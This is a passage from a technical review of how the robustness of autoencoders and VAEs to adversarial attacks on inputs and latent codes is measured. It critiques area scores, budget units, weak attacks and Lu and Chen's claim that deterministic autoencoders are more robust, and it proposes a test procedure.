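Results at a single attack budget can mislead, as studies of input attacks on classifiers show. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested published CIFAR-10 models. When each pixel could change by 1/255 of the brightness range, a model trained on attacked images got 38% of the test images wrong, and another trained with a different robust loss got 43% wrong. At 8/255 the second model did better, with 73% wrong compared with 92% for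 the first. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that a standard ranking of robust classifiers also depends on the budget. When they varied it, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

A curve's starting height depends on what the tester compares the damaged output with. *PoDAR* (2026) adds random noise to the codes of audio autoencoders and compares the decoded sound with the original recording. Its curves therefore start at the error that each autoencoder makes without noise, and they mix reconstruction quality with resistance to noise. New figures from the comparison in *RAC* show the effect. With noise of half the codes' standard deviation, the four-step decoder's peak signal-to-noise ratio was 1.33 decibels better than TAESD's. But it was 0.54 decibels better without noise, so only 0.79 decibels come from greater resistance. For input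 attacks on image codecs, *NIC-RobustBench* (2025) uses a score that stays near zero if compression degrades the attacked image no more than the clean one.

### Two area scores

The area under the curve is usually used to summarize robustness because a single number is easier to compare than a curve. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, introduced such a score for input attacks that try to make the output resemble a target image. For each pair of original and target images, they ran the attack with 51 different penalties on the size of the input change. Each run gives one point on the curve, showing how far the input moved and how far the output still is from the target.

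They then rescale both axes using limits set by the images and the model. The horizontal axis runs from no change to the distance between the original and the target, since an attacker who changes the input that much could submit the target itself. The vertical axis runs from the distance before the attack down to the distance between the target and the model's own reconstruction of it. The area under the rescaled curve is the AUDDC (area under the distortion–distortion curve), and a value near 1 means that the attack had almost no effect.

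Suppose the unattacked output is 10 units from the target and an attack brings it to 6. If the model's own reconstruction of the target is 2 units off, the attack has covered 4 of a possible 8 units, or half. For a blurrier model whose reconstruction is 4 units off, the same change covers 4 of a possible 6 units, or two thirds. Measuring attacks by this fraction keeps a model from appearing robust merely because it reconstructs the target poorly.

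Lu and Chen adapted the idea to latent attacks as AADDC, and describe their SSIM version as having the same definition. But they replaced the model's own limits with fixed lines, at 0.15 for LPIPS and 0.4 for SSIM, and left the budget axis unchanged. The score is the area between the curve and the line, measured below the line for LPIPS, where low values are good, and above it for SSIM.

The position of the line affects the result. For example, suppose two models both have an LPIPS of 0.02 at a budget of 0. If LPIPS rises linearly to 0.10 for model A and 0.08 for model B as the budget increases to 1, their averages are 0.06 and 0.05.

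| Limit line | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 11% |
| 0.12 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.010 | 17% |
| 0.06, ignoring area beyond the line | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 33% |

"B is 11% more robust" therefore has no meaning unless the line is given too. The absolute difference is stable only while the line stays clear of both curves. Lu and Chen moved their lines to 0.06 and 0.75 for a later experiment, so its scores aren't comparable with their earlier ones.

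The score also depends on the range of budgets. With the line at 0.15, a model that no attack could damage would score 0.15 over budgets from 0 to 1, the range used for MNIST, and 0.30 over budgets from 0 to 2, the range used for CelebA. Dividing the area by the width of the range would remove this difference.

An area score doesn't show the shape of the curve, whichever line is chosen. A model that stays at 0.02 up to a budget of 0.5 and then jumps to 0.10 has the same area as model A, but an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can't damage it and can visibly damage A. An area score should therefore accompany the curve.

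### The same budget on different scales

If we multiply every code in an autoencoder by 10 and have the decoder first divide by 10, the new model rebuilds every image exactly as before. But a change of ε in its code has the same effect as a change of ε/10 in the old one. For the linear decoder with a sensitivity of 5, the best attack with a budget of 0.5 moves the output by 2.5 before the rescaling and by 0.25 after it, so the squared error falls by a factor of 100. On a plot of error against ε, the model seems far more robust, although it has not improved.

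A KL term with a small weight hardly enforces the unit scale of a standard Gaussian prior on the latent codes. Developers of latent diffusion models therefore multiply the codes by a constant to bring their standard deviation to about 1. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) gives this constant as 0.18215 for the first Stable Diffusion and 0.13025 for the later SDXL, which implies standard deviations of about 5.5 and 7.7. *OmniRSI* (2026) gives 1.5305 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.65 if its developers followed the same rule. Changing one entry of a code by 0.5 would then shift it by 0.07 standard deviations in SDXL and 0.77 in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

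The obvious remedy is to state the budget as a multiple of the codes' standard deviation over the dataset. *RAC* and *Adapters as Data* (2026) both do this for random noise. *Adapters as Data* compresses small sets of weights that teach an image generator a person's identity. To make weights and codes comparable, it disturbs each by the same fraction of its standard deviation. At a fraction of 0.75, the disturbed weights no longer worked, while the disturbed codes still gave recognisable people.

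Another possible unit is the posterior standard deviation σ, the noise level to which the decoder has adapted in training. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) provides some theoretical support for it. The paper proves that if a VAE's sampled outputs usually stay within some distance of the expected picture, they will still do so when the code shifts by less than a margin that depends on the smallest σ. However, this shift applies to the whole distribution before sampling. An attacker who changes the code after sampling faces no remaining randomness, so the margin does not guarantee robustness to a latent attack.

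Results can look very different in the two units. *PoDAR* reports both for two audio VAEs, Stable Audio 1.0 and 2.0, each trained with and without an added loss that separates loudness from content. The last two columns convert a change of 0.5 in one entry.

| Model | Code spread | Average σ | 0.5 in spreads | 0.5 in σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio 1.0 | 1.482 | 0.006 | 0.34 | about 83 |
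| Stable Audio 1.0, added loss | 0.395 | 0.002 | 1.27 | about 250 |
| Stable Audio 2.0 | 0.993 | 0.120 | 0.50 | 4.2 |
| Stable Audio 2.0, added loss | 0.863 | 0.124 | 0.58 | 4.0 |

The change is smaller for the ordinary Stable Audio 1.0 than for either version of 2.0 when measured in spreads, but about 20 times as large when measured in σ. A budget in σ also makes the test easy for a model with collapsed noise, because the attacker is allowed to move its codes very little. Deterministic autoencoders have no σ. Comparisons should therefore use code spread, with a second curve in σ if all the models are variational. On a radio link, it also makes sense to measure the power of the disturbance relative to that of the signal, because the attacker has to supply that power.

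A single measure of spread for the whole code hides how much the codes vary in each direction. *PoDAR* shapes its noise by the covariance of the codes, so a given noise level means the same relative shift along every principal direction. A latent attacker's budget could be scaled the same way, but the attacker could then hardly move in directions where the codes barely vary. A DAE's decoder may be untrained in those directions. The test would miss this weakness, so a second test with an equal budget in all directions is also needed.

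For targeted attacks, another solution is to adapt Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues' rescaling of the horizontal axis to latent codes. The tester would divide the size of the change by the distance between the original's code and the target's code. Multiplying all codes by 10 multiplies both distances by 10, so the curve stays the same. At the right-hand end of the axis, an attacker can send the target's own code, which no properly working decoder could resist.

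### How a weak attack flatters a model

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, since a better search might have succeeded. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high robustness score can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the score alone doesn't show which.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues attacked a simple VAE and DRAW, a VAE that builds up its image in steps, by changing the input in two ways. One attack tried to match the target's code, and the other tried to match the target image at the output. The table gives AUDDC × 100, averaged over MNIST, CelebA and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

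| Model | Attack matches the code | Attack matches the output |
|---|---|---|
| Simple VAE | 25 | 27 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 95 | 47 |

DRAW would seem nearly invulnerable if it were tested only with the code-matching attack. But without its attention mechanism, which selects the part of the picture to work on, DRAW is no more resistant to the output-matching attack than the simple VAE. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also report an average over both attacks, which is 51 for DRAW without attention and 26 for the simple VAE. A real attacker, however, would use whichever attack works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing classifiers, therefore recommends keeping the worst result for each example across all attacks.

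### Layers that starve the attack of gradient

Some networks unintentionally weaken gradient attacks. The attacker computes the gradient by backpropagation, which multiplies it by each layer's transposed weight matrix in turn. If one of these matrices has a singular value of 0.001, that layer shrinks the gradient's component along the corresponding singular vector to a thousandth of its size.

A weak gradient doesn't hinder the attack in a linear network, because the gradient is weak only in directions that hardly affect the output. But in a nonlinear network, a direction that has little effect near the starting point may change the output greatly farther away, and an attack that receives no gradient in that direction won't explore it.

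Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, which they revised in June 2026, propose an attack called GRILL to get around this. Their attacker changes the input image. For a network of n layers, let δₖ be the distance between the clean and the attacked signal after layer k, and δ* the distance between the two final outputs. The attacker maximises

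loss = δ* × (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ₋₁)

By the product rule, its gradient is

(Σ δₖ) ∇δ* + δ* Σ ∇δₖ

An ordinary output attack uses only ∇δ*. If the deeper layers reduce this gradient to almost zero, the second term still gives the attacker a direction, because the earlier layers' gradients don't have to pass through the later ones. The factor δ* gives these gradients more weight when the output is already changing. When Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues removed this factor and just summed the layer distances, the attack became weaker.

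The tests covered five autoencoders: β-VAE and TC-VAE, which use extra penalties to separate the factors in a code; NVAE, which stacks latent layers; DiffAE, which decodes with a diffusion model; and MAE, a deterministic model that learns by filling in masked parts of images. Each attack applied the same disturbance to every image, with a limit on how much each pixel could change, and the output's L2 distortion was measured on 2,000 samples. The table shows how much more distortion GRILL caused than the strongest existing attack. The last column shows results against a defence that resamples the code towards more probable values before decoding, which the attacks take into account.

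| Autoencoder | Near-zero singular values | Gain without defence | Gain against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | in many layers | 38% to 57% | up to 102% |
| DiffAE | in the last encoder layer | 14% to 16% | up to 15% |
| TC-VAE | no extreme ones | up to 13% | up to 35% |
| β-VAE | no extreme ones | about none | up to 78% |
| MAE | no extreme ones | about none | none |

Testing with the older attacks would have underestimated the damage to an undefended NVAE by roughly 28% to 36%, but the damage to β-VAE hardly at all. A weak attack can therefore change how models rank, as well as make them all look more robust. It can also make a defence look more effective than it is, since the older attacks were adequate for the plain β-VAE but not for the defended one.

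GRILL's gains are good evidence that the usual attacks were too weak. The evidence that near-zero singular values were the cause is less complete, because TC-VAE also showed a gain although it had no extreme singular values. On NVAE and DiffAE, where decoding takes a lot of compute, both GRILL and the attack it was compared with in the undefended tests used only the encoder. The largest gains on undefended models are therefore measured against an attack on the code, and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues' DRAW results show how weak such attacks can be.

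In a latent attack, only the decoder's layers can weaken the gradient. To adapt GRILL, the attacker would start from the code z, count only the decoder's layers in the sum, and limit how much z changes, rather than how much the pixels change. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues did not test this version, so the size of any gain is unknown. The method also needs continuous codes, so it cannot be applied directly to codecs that choose codes from a fixed set, such as those Xi and Zhu attacked.

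### A test procedure

The following procedure combines these lessons with the checklist for classifiers, adapted to attacks on codes.

1. Match the models' reconstruction quality before attacking them. A decoder that ignores its code and always produces the same grey picture is perfectly robust and useless. Tune the regulariser's weight until the clean errors agree, or plot robustness against clean error for several weights. Measure the attack's damage against each model's own clean output.

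2. Set the budget in units of code spread, and say whether it limits the Euclidean length or each entry. Extend the curve far enough for the attack to succeed completely. For a targeted attack, there is a built-in check: once the budget covers the distance to the target's code, the attack must get at least as close to the target as the model's own reconstruction. If it doesn't, the search is at fault.

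3. Disturb the same codes with random noise of the same length. The checklist suggests at least 10,000 random draws per example. If any of them does more damage than the deliberate attack, the attack needs improving. Report the ratio between the two as well.

4. Start the search from at least ten random points and keep the most damaging result for each code. In a test of input attacks on a classifier, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) found that 100 search steps without restarts lowered the accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. With 1,000 restarts, it fell to 52.9% on a subset of the test images.

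5. Try several step sizes, most of them well below the budget (unlike the step in most of Lu and Chen's PGD runs), and double the number of steps until the damage stops growing. Add at least one attack that works differently, such as an adapted GRILL or a search that uses no gradients.

6. Train several copies of each model from different random starting weights, and compare the gap between model types with the variation between copies. Thousands of test images can't replace this, because they all pass through the same decoder. Lu and Chen's MMD-VAE for MNIST has an LPIPS-based score of 0.069 in one of their comparisons and 0.043 in another, with the same limit line and supposedly the same attack settings. Differences smaller than that need more than one trained copy to be convincing.

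7. Check whether the altered codes are plausible under the prior, and report the damage both for all permitted codes and for the plausible ones alone. For 128 standard Gaussian entries, the squared length of a code averages 128 with a standard deviation of 16. A Euclidean change of 0.5 raises a typical code's squared length by at most 0.7 standard deviations, so a check on length would miss it. A change of 1 in every entry, at right angles to the code, raises it by 8. Real codes may not fit the prior, though. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026) measured heavy tails and strong correlations between entries in Stable Diffusion's codes for CelebA faces. The tester should therefore also compare altered codes with a held-out set of unaltered ones, for instance by calculating their density under the aggregated posterior.

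## Are deterministic autoencoders more robust to latent attacks?

In 2023, Lu and Chen found that every deterministic autoencoder (DAE) they tested scored better under a latent attack than its variational counterpart, and they concluded that DAEs are more robust in the latent space. Theory weakly suggests the opposite, because sampling noise should make a VAE's decoder slightly flatter as long as training hasn't reduced the noise to near zero.

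They trained their matched MMD and SWT pairs on each of three datasets, giving six pairs. The two models in a pair differ only in whether the encoder samples its code. They attacked the models using PGD with an all-black target and the same settings as in their earlier tests on VAEs. The scores below are AADDC (larger means more robust), with limit lines at 0.15 for LPIPS and 0.4 for SSIM.

| Dataset | Regulariser | Measure | VAE | DAE | DAE's lead | Lead in % |
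|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MMD | LPIPS | 0.0431 | 0.0490 | 0.0059 | 13.7 |
| MNIST | SWT | LPIPS | 0.0432 | 0.0489 | 0.0057 | 13.2 |
| MNIST | MMD | SSIM | 0.1830 | 0.2034 | 0.0204 | 11.1 |
| MNIST | SWT | SSIM | 0.1833 | 0.2033 | 0.0200 | 10.9 |
| FashionMNIST | MMD | LPIPS | 0.0329 | 0.0339 | 0.0010 | 3.0 |
| FashionMNIST | SWT | LPIPS | 0.0316 | 0.0334 | 0.0018 | 5.7 |
| FashionMNIST | MMD | SSIM | 0.1679 | 0.1697 | 0.0018 | 1.1 |
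| FashionMNIST | SWT | SSIM | 0.1653 | 0.1659 | 0.0006 | 0.4 |
| CelebA | MMD | LPIPS | 0.0375 | 0.0376 | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
| CelebA | SWT | LPIPS | 0.0366 | 0.0370 | 0.0004 | 1.1 |
| CelebA | MMD | SSIM | 0.2243 | 0.2252 | 0.0009 | 0.4 |
| CelebA | SWT | SSIM | 0.2228 | 0.2231 | 0.0003 | 0.1 |

The percentages depend on where the limit lines lie, so average picture quality is a more useful comparison. If the MNIST budgets ran from 0 to 1, as in the earlier tests, and the LPIPS curves stayed below their limit line and the SSIM curves above theirs, the MMD-VAE averaged an LPIPS of 0.107 and an SSIM of 0.583, and the MMD-DAE averaged 0.101 and 0.603. The attack therefore did about 5% less damage to the DAE, whether damage is measured as LPIPS or as 1 − SSIM. On CelebA, the two SSIM curves in each pair differ by less than 0.001 on average, which is too little to see.

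### Twelve wins from six pairs

The twelve comparisons count as only six independent ones, because the LPIPS and SSIM scores of each pair come from the same attacked pictures. If VAEs and DAEs were equally robust, all six would favour the DAE once in 64 times, compared with once in 4,096 for twelve independent comparisons.

Even six comparisons may be too many. On MNIST, the two VAEs have almost identical scores, and so do the two DAEs. Training may vary very little from one run to the next, in which case a lead of 0.006 is real. Or the regularisers may have had so little weight that both produced nearly the same model from the same starting weights, in which case MNIST supplies one comparison instead of two. Lu and Chen report neither the weights of the regularisers nor how they set the starting weights.

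On the other two datasets, the choice of regulariser matters about as much as whether the model samples. On CelebA, the MMD-VAE does better than the SWT-DAE on both measures (0.0375 against 0.0370, and 0.2243 against 0.2231). DAEs win every comparison on CelebA only if each is compared with the VAE that has the same regulariser.

Lu and Chen report no repeated training runs and no error bars. Rubenstein and colleagues trained five deterministic and five random-encoder models on CelebA for each code length, all with an MMD penalty. With 128-entry codes, the FID of the deterministic models varied by 1.7% (one standard deviation) and their reconstruction error by 0.1%. AADDC may vary as much as FID or as little as reconstruction error. If it varies as much as FID, all four CelebA differences are within the variation expected between training runs.

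### The same VAEs scored twice

In an earlier comparison of three VAEs, Lu and Chen scored an MMD-VAE and an SWT-VAE on each dataset, using an all-black target and the same stated limit lines as in the later comparison. The LPIPS scores from the two comparisons should match, but they don't.

| Model | Score among VAEs | Score in the VAE–DAE test | Change | DAE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD-VAE, MNIST | 0.069 | 0.0431 | −0.026 | 0.0059 |
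| SWT-VAE, MNIST | 0.129 | 0.0432 | −0.086 | 0.0057 |
| MMD-VAE, FashionMNIST | 0.115 | 0.0329 | −0.082 | 0.0010 |
| SWT-VAE, FashionMNIST | 0.098 | 0.0316 | −0.066 | 0.0018 |
| MMD-VAE, CelebA | 0.115 | 0.0375 | −0.078 | 0.0001 |
| SWT-VAE, CelebA | 0.122 | 0.0366 | −0.085 | 0.0004 |

The SSIM scores also fell, by factors of between 1.5 and 2.8. Lu and Chen don't mention the discrepancy. Halving the range of budgets wouldn't be enough to explain it. If quality only gets worse as the budget grows, the first half of the range contains at least half the area, so halving the range would at most halve the scores, but most of the LPIPS scores fell to about a third or less.

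A harsher test could lower every score and still compare VAEs with DAEs fairly, but the change didn't affect all models alike. On MNIST, the SWT-VAE scored nearly twice as high as the MMD-VAE the first time, but the two were level the second time. Either Lu and Chen retrained the models and the new copies behaved differently, or the new test failed to detect a large difference between them. If retraining can change the gap between two models' scores by 0.06, comparing one trained copy of each can't establish a lead of 0.006.

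The comparison omits the KL-trained VAE, the most common kind, because it has no deterministic counterpart. In the earlier test of three VAEs, its LPIPS scores were 0.098, 0.098 and 0.134 on the three datasets, at least twice those of any DAE in the later test. This gap is better treated as a reason not to combine the two sets of scores than as evidence that the standard VAE is far more robust than every DAE.

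### What else could produce the lead

If a DAE's codes are 5% more widely spread than its twin's, the same budget changes them by a smaller fraction of their spread. That alone would produce the MNIST result if damage grows roughly in proportion to this fraction. Both regularisers push the codes towards the same Gaussian, but only as strongly as their weights allow, and Lu and Chen don't report the resulting spread.

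It is also unclear whether the VAE's starting code was the mean μ or a random draw. If Lu and Chen drew separate codes for the reference picture and the attack, the VAE's sampling noise, which the DAE lacks, would count as damage even at an attack budget of zero.

Lu and Chen's DAEs may also have seemed more robust because the attack on them was weaker. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues showed, for input attacks, that a badly conditioned decoder can shrink the attacker's gradient. But a small gradient alone would not have weakened Lu and Chen's attack, because its sign steps ignore the gradient's size. Only a gradient that pointed in an unhelpful direction would have weakened it.

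The black target also limits what the comparison can show. *From Points to Spheres* (2025) reports the effect of raising the first eight of the 128 entries in a plain autoencoder's code by 0.1 to 15. Small increases made little difference to the decoded digit, but large ones could turn the image pure black. A digit decoder may simply produce black once a code leaves the region it was trained on. If so, a black-target attack would measure how far a code can move before it leaves that region, and would reveal little about how easily an attacker could turn a 3 into an 8. In the same autoencoder, codes on a straight line between a 3 and an 8 decoded to a smooth transition, so an attacker with a large enough perturbation budget could follow that line without producing a black image. Lu and Chen give no DAE results for other targets or for untargeted attacks.

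### Reasons a deterministic decoder might resist better

Lu and Chen blame the VAE's weakness on gaps and discontinuities in its latent space. That can't by itself explain why a VAE would be less robust than its deterministic counterpart, since the same regulariser penalises the same mismatch with the prior in both. If the deterministic model really is more robust, and the difference doesn't come from the test, sampling has to be the cause, either directly or through its effect on training.

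Sampling could reduce robustness by pushing the means closer together. Matching the prior limits the total variance of each code entry to about 1. If noise accounts for 0.1 of that, the means have a variance of only 0.9 and lie about 5% closer together than the codes of a DAE. A decoder that still turns each mean into a sharp picture has to change about 5% faster between them, so an attacker needs a smaller change to the code. The linear decoder discussed earlier avoids this by pulling every output towards the average, which blurs the pictures. A nonlinear decoder can keep the pictures sharp and change steeply between the means.

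This effect would match the MNIST result in size if σ were about 0.3. That value isn't unusual for a VAE with a strong KL term, but the models in the comparison have no KL term, and Lu and Chen don't report σ. In the MMD models of Rubenstein and colleagues, σ was typically below 0.007. At that level, the means lose less than 0.01% of their spread, which is too little to explain the result.

A KL term does not guarantee much noise, as *SpeeDiff*'s figures showed. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* tested a small image VAE and found that the posterior variance ranged from 10⁻⁸ at a KL weight of one millionth to 0.94 at a weight of 8. "VAE" can therefore mean a decoder trained with a σ of 0.0001 or of 0.97, so a comparison of VAEs and deterministic autoencoders that omits σ leaves out the one quantity that is supposed to distinguish them.

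Training noise might also make the VAE's decoder flat near each code but steep just beyond, as in the earlier example. Lu and Chen's attack budgets may well be large enough to reach the steep region.

*Likelihood-Free Variational Autoencoders* (2025) recounts Ghosh and colleagues' argument that explicit regularisation can replace a VAE's noise. That argument doesn't apply to Lu and Chen's DAEs, because they regularise only the codes, and no term in their loss directly limits how much the decoder's output changes when the code changes.

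### Reasons to expect the opposite

*Variance Constrained Autoencoding* (2020) argues that encoder noise during training keeps similar images together in the latent space. When the decoder receives a neighbouring code instead of the intended one, the reconstruction error is smallest if that neighbour belongs to a similar image. A deterministic encoder is trained without this noise, so only the network's natural continuity keeps similar images together, and quite different images are more likely to have nearby codes.

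Rubenstein and colleagues' grey squares show how this can happen. The squares vary only in brightness, so a deterministic encoder maps them to a single curve of codes. Training curls up the curve to fill a two-dimensional latent space, and larger batches curl it more tightly. Neighbouring strands of the curve can represent different shades, so a short step from one strand to the next could change the picture more than an equally long step along the curve.

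Curling becomes a problem when a code has more entries than the data need, which is more likely for 128 entries on CelebA than for ten on MNIST. That would be consistent with the DAE's shrinking lead across Lu and Chen's datasets. They suggest that the difference declines as the code gets longer, but their experiment can't support this because the dataset and the range of budgets changed along with the code length. The change from grey digits to colour faces could itself be responsible, since a black target image is much further from a face than from a digit.

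Rubenstein and colleagues varied code length on one dataset, CelebA, but they measured the quality of generated images and ran no attacks. Deterministic and random encoders performed nearly the same with codes of 32, 64 or 128 entries. With 256 entries, the deterministic models did worse, with an FID of 147.6 ± 2.3 compared with 139.8 ± 4.2 for the random ones (lower is better). They attribute this gap to the noise that survived in a few of the entries.

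Rolínek and colleagues found that sensitive directions in KL-trained VAEs line up with single code entries. This alignment also favours the VAE when the attack budget limits each entry separately, but it may be absent in a model whose noise has collapsed.

### Later tests with random noise

No one appears to have repeated Lu and Chen's comparison with a latent attack. The abstract of the journal version, published in *Neural Computing and Applications* in March 2024, keeps the preprint's claim about deterministic models word for word. The only substantive change in the abstract is that Lu and Chen now credit adversarial training with improving "generative autoencoders" rather than VAEs.

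The closest later comparisons add random noise to the codes, and their results favour training with noise. In *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) trained five autoencoders on ImageNet and measured how FID between originals and reconstructions rose as they added more noise to the codes. A plain autoencoder and a denoising autoencoder did reasonably well at very low noise but deteriorated sharply as it increased. An ordinary VAE's FID hardly changed at any noise level. Stable Diffusion's VAE and the team's own model, which also encodes each image as a distribution, reconstructed images well and tolerated noise better than the two deterministic models.

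The ordinary VAE's flat curve is less impressive than it looks, because its output was already poor before any noise was added. Its FID was 17.41, against 6.21 for the plain autoencoder and 3.97 for the denoising one. The plain autoencoder is also a poor stand-in for Lu and Chen's DAEs. It has no regulariser on its codes, so nothing in its loss fixes their spread, and a narrow spread would make the same amount of noise more harmful. The two stronger models also benefited from losses that reward perceptual quality. Lee and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against the robustness of unregularised deterministic models, but it doesn't show how a DAE with an MMD penalty would do.

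*Latent Space Characterization of Autoencoder Variants* (2024) is sometimes relevant to the same argument, since it finds that the latent space of a VAE is smooth while those of a convolutional and a denoising autoencoder are not. But it examines how the set of codes changes as noise is added to the input images. Even when that set is smooth, small changes to a code can still cause large changes in the decoder's output.

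A cleaner experiment keeps one design and varies only the training noise. *Geometric Autoencoder for Diffusion Models* (Liu, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses an encoder that outputs a single code, rescales that code to a fixed size, and adds noise of random strength before decoding. The rescaling prevents the encoder from reducing the noise's effect by spreading its codes further apart. Decoders trained with stronger noise tolerated more noise when tested, but their reconstructions from noise-free codes were slightly worse. For 32-entry codes at each position in the image, raising the noise setting from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 27.78 to 26.99 decibels.

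*Geometric Autoencoder* has a deterministic encoder and no KL term, yet its decoder gets the benefit usually credited to the VAE. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* reports something similar for decoders attached to ready-made image encoders. Training the decoder on noisy codes improved a diffusion model's images for every encoder tested, and lowered the FID from 16.14 to 8.38 for the weakest. The useful distinction may therefore be whether the decoder was trained on noisy codes, which is possible with either kind of encoder.

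The amount of noise isn't the whole explanation either. In *Taming Sampling Perturbations*, the average variance was almost the same with a KL weight of 1 (0.07) as with the paper's own variance loss (0.06), but the variance loss gave generated images a better FID, 18.90 compared with 23.18. Part of the difference may come from clean reconstruction, which was also better with the variance loss. The paper attributes the gain to noise that adapts to the decoder's sensitivity at each point.

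These results conflict with Lu and Chen's only if decoders that tolerate random noise also tolerate attacks. A decoder that is flat near each code and steep farther out would do well in the noise tests and badly in Lu and Chen's. Liu and colleagues' design could distinguish between the explanations if someone replaced the random test noise with a latent attack. The setting with no training noise would serve as the deterministic model, and the others would show the effect of each increase in σ. As σ rises, damage at a given attack budget should fall if sampling mainly flattens the decoder and rise if noise mainly crowds the codes. The rise should appear only in a version where a regulariser fixes the total variance, because *Geometric Autoencoder* rescales its codes before it adds the noise.

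## Does robustness to altered inputs carry over to altered codes?

Most experiments on attacks against autoencoders alter the input rather than the latent code. Lu and Chen list resistance to input attacks among the VAE's strengths, then discuss its weakness in the latent space. The success of an input attack depends on both the encoder and the decoder, so resistance to input attacks does not guarantee resistance to latent attacks.

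### Matching a code or matching a picture

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways to make an image x come out as a chosen target x_t. In both, d is the change to the pixels and C is the price the attacker puts on a visible change:

- Output-matching attack: find the d that minimises ‖dec(enc(x + d)) − x_t‖ + C‖d‖.
- Code-matching attack: find the d that minimises KL[q(z|x + d) ‖ q(z|x_t)] + C‖d‖.

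An untargeted attacker instead pushes the output, or the code, as far as possible from where it started, within a limit on d.

Kos and colleagues tried both targeted versions on a VAE-GAN, a VAE whose decoder also learns from a second network trained to distinguish its pictures from real ones. They tried to make SVHN photographs of house numbers decode to a particular 0. About 85 of 100 pictures came out as convincing zeros with the code-matching attack, which used Euclidean distance between codes, compared with about 5 with the output-matching attack.

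This gap doesn't hold generally. The two attacks tied on MNIST, and output-matching did better on CelebA. On SVHN, the code-matching attack also changed the images more (an average Euclidean distance of 2.80, compared with 2.36 for output-matching), which may explain part of its lead. Its one clear practical advantage is speed. It never runs the decoder, and it took 242 seconds to produce 1,000 SVHN attacks, compared with 895 for output-matching.

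In a third attack from the same paper, Kos and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the digit from the latent code, then altered MNIST images until the classifier predicted a wrong digit of their choice. This succeeded every time, but the decoder often failed to generate the chosen digit. A code that causes a classifier to make a particular error therefore doesn't necessarily cause the decoder to make the same one.

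Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues compared more models. They tested 72 combinations of three datasets, six VAEs, two code sizes and the two attacks, each on 20 pairs of original and target images. The table gives their area score (times 100, higher is more resistant), both averaged over the two attacks and for output-matching alone.

| Model | Both attacks | Output-matching only |
|---|---|---|
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 71 | 47 |
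| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 51 | 26 |
| DRAW, 1 step, with attention | 35 | 37 |
| Convolutional VAE | 30 | 33 |
| Simple VAE | 26 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 23 | 27 |

Averaging again makes the 16-step DRAW without attention look better than it does under output-matching alone, where it comes last. The convolutional VAE's lead over the simple one comes from MNIST (56 against 35 under output-matching). On SVHN they tie, and on CelebA the simple VAE is slightly ahead. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues found that no attack came close to the target without visibly distorting the input, so they regard autoencoders as harder to attack than classifiers. Their scores cover the whole path from input to output, so we can't tell from them how much of DRAW's resistance comes from its decoder.

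### The input direction that moves the code furthest

Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, work out the best small change for an untargeted attacker who wants to move the code. Let J be the encoder's Jacobian, its matrix of slopes from pixels to code entries. A change η to the image then moves the code by a squared distance of about

ηᵀGη, where G = JᵀJ

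G is the pullback metric, which measures the distance between two images by the distance between their codes. A VAE's encoder outputs both μ and σ, and averaging over the sampling noise gives

G = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

The change η of a given length that moves the code furthest lies along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is 9, a unit change to the image in that direction moves the code by 3. This is the calculation used to find a linear decoder's most sensitive direction, applied here to the encoder. An attacker can make the change in one step. In Khan and Storkey's examples from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CelebA, a step along this direction left the input looking much the same but ruined the reconstruction.

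They then trained 50 β-VAEs per dataset on MNIST and FashionMNIST, with a KL weight β between 0.01 and 10. The largest eigenvalue fell as β rose, and the attack needed a larger step to do the same damage. The second finding is less solid than it looks, because their formula for the attack multiplies the step size by the eigenvalue. If the experiments followed this formula, a model with a large eigenvalue received a larger change in pixels at the same nominal step.

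Their other score, the entropy of the eigenvalues, −Σ λ ln λ, is a worse guide than the largest eigenvalue. When the eigenvalues sum to 1, the entropy is high if the encoder is equally sensitive in all directions, but they read it as low in that case. For example, two equal eigenvalues of 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 have 0.33. If the eigenvalues aren't scaled to sum to 1, the score mixes their size with their evenness.

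An attacker who wants to change the decoded picture should include the decoder in G. Khan and Storkey give this version, but their main experiments leave the decoder out, and the two versions can rank input directions differently. Suppose the encoder stretches one input direction by 3 and another by 1, and the decoder stretches the resulting changes in the code by 0.1 and 5. A unit change in the first direction then moves the code by 3 and the picture by 0.3, while a unit change in the second moves the code by 1 and the picture by 5.

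### One product, many ways to split it

By the chain rule, a small change d to the input changes the output by about

J_dec J_enc d

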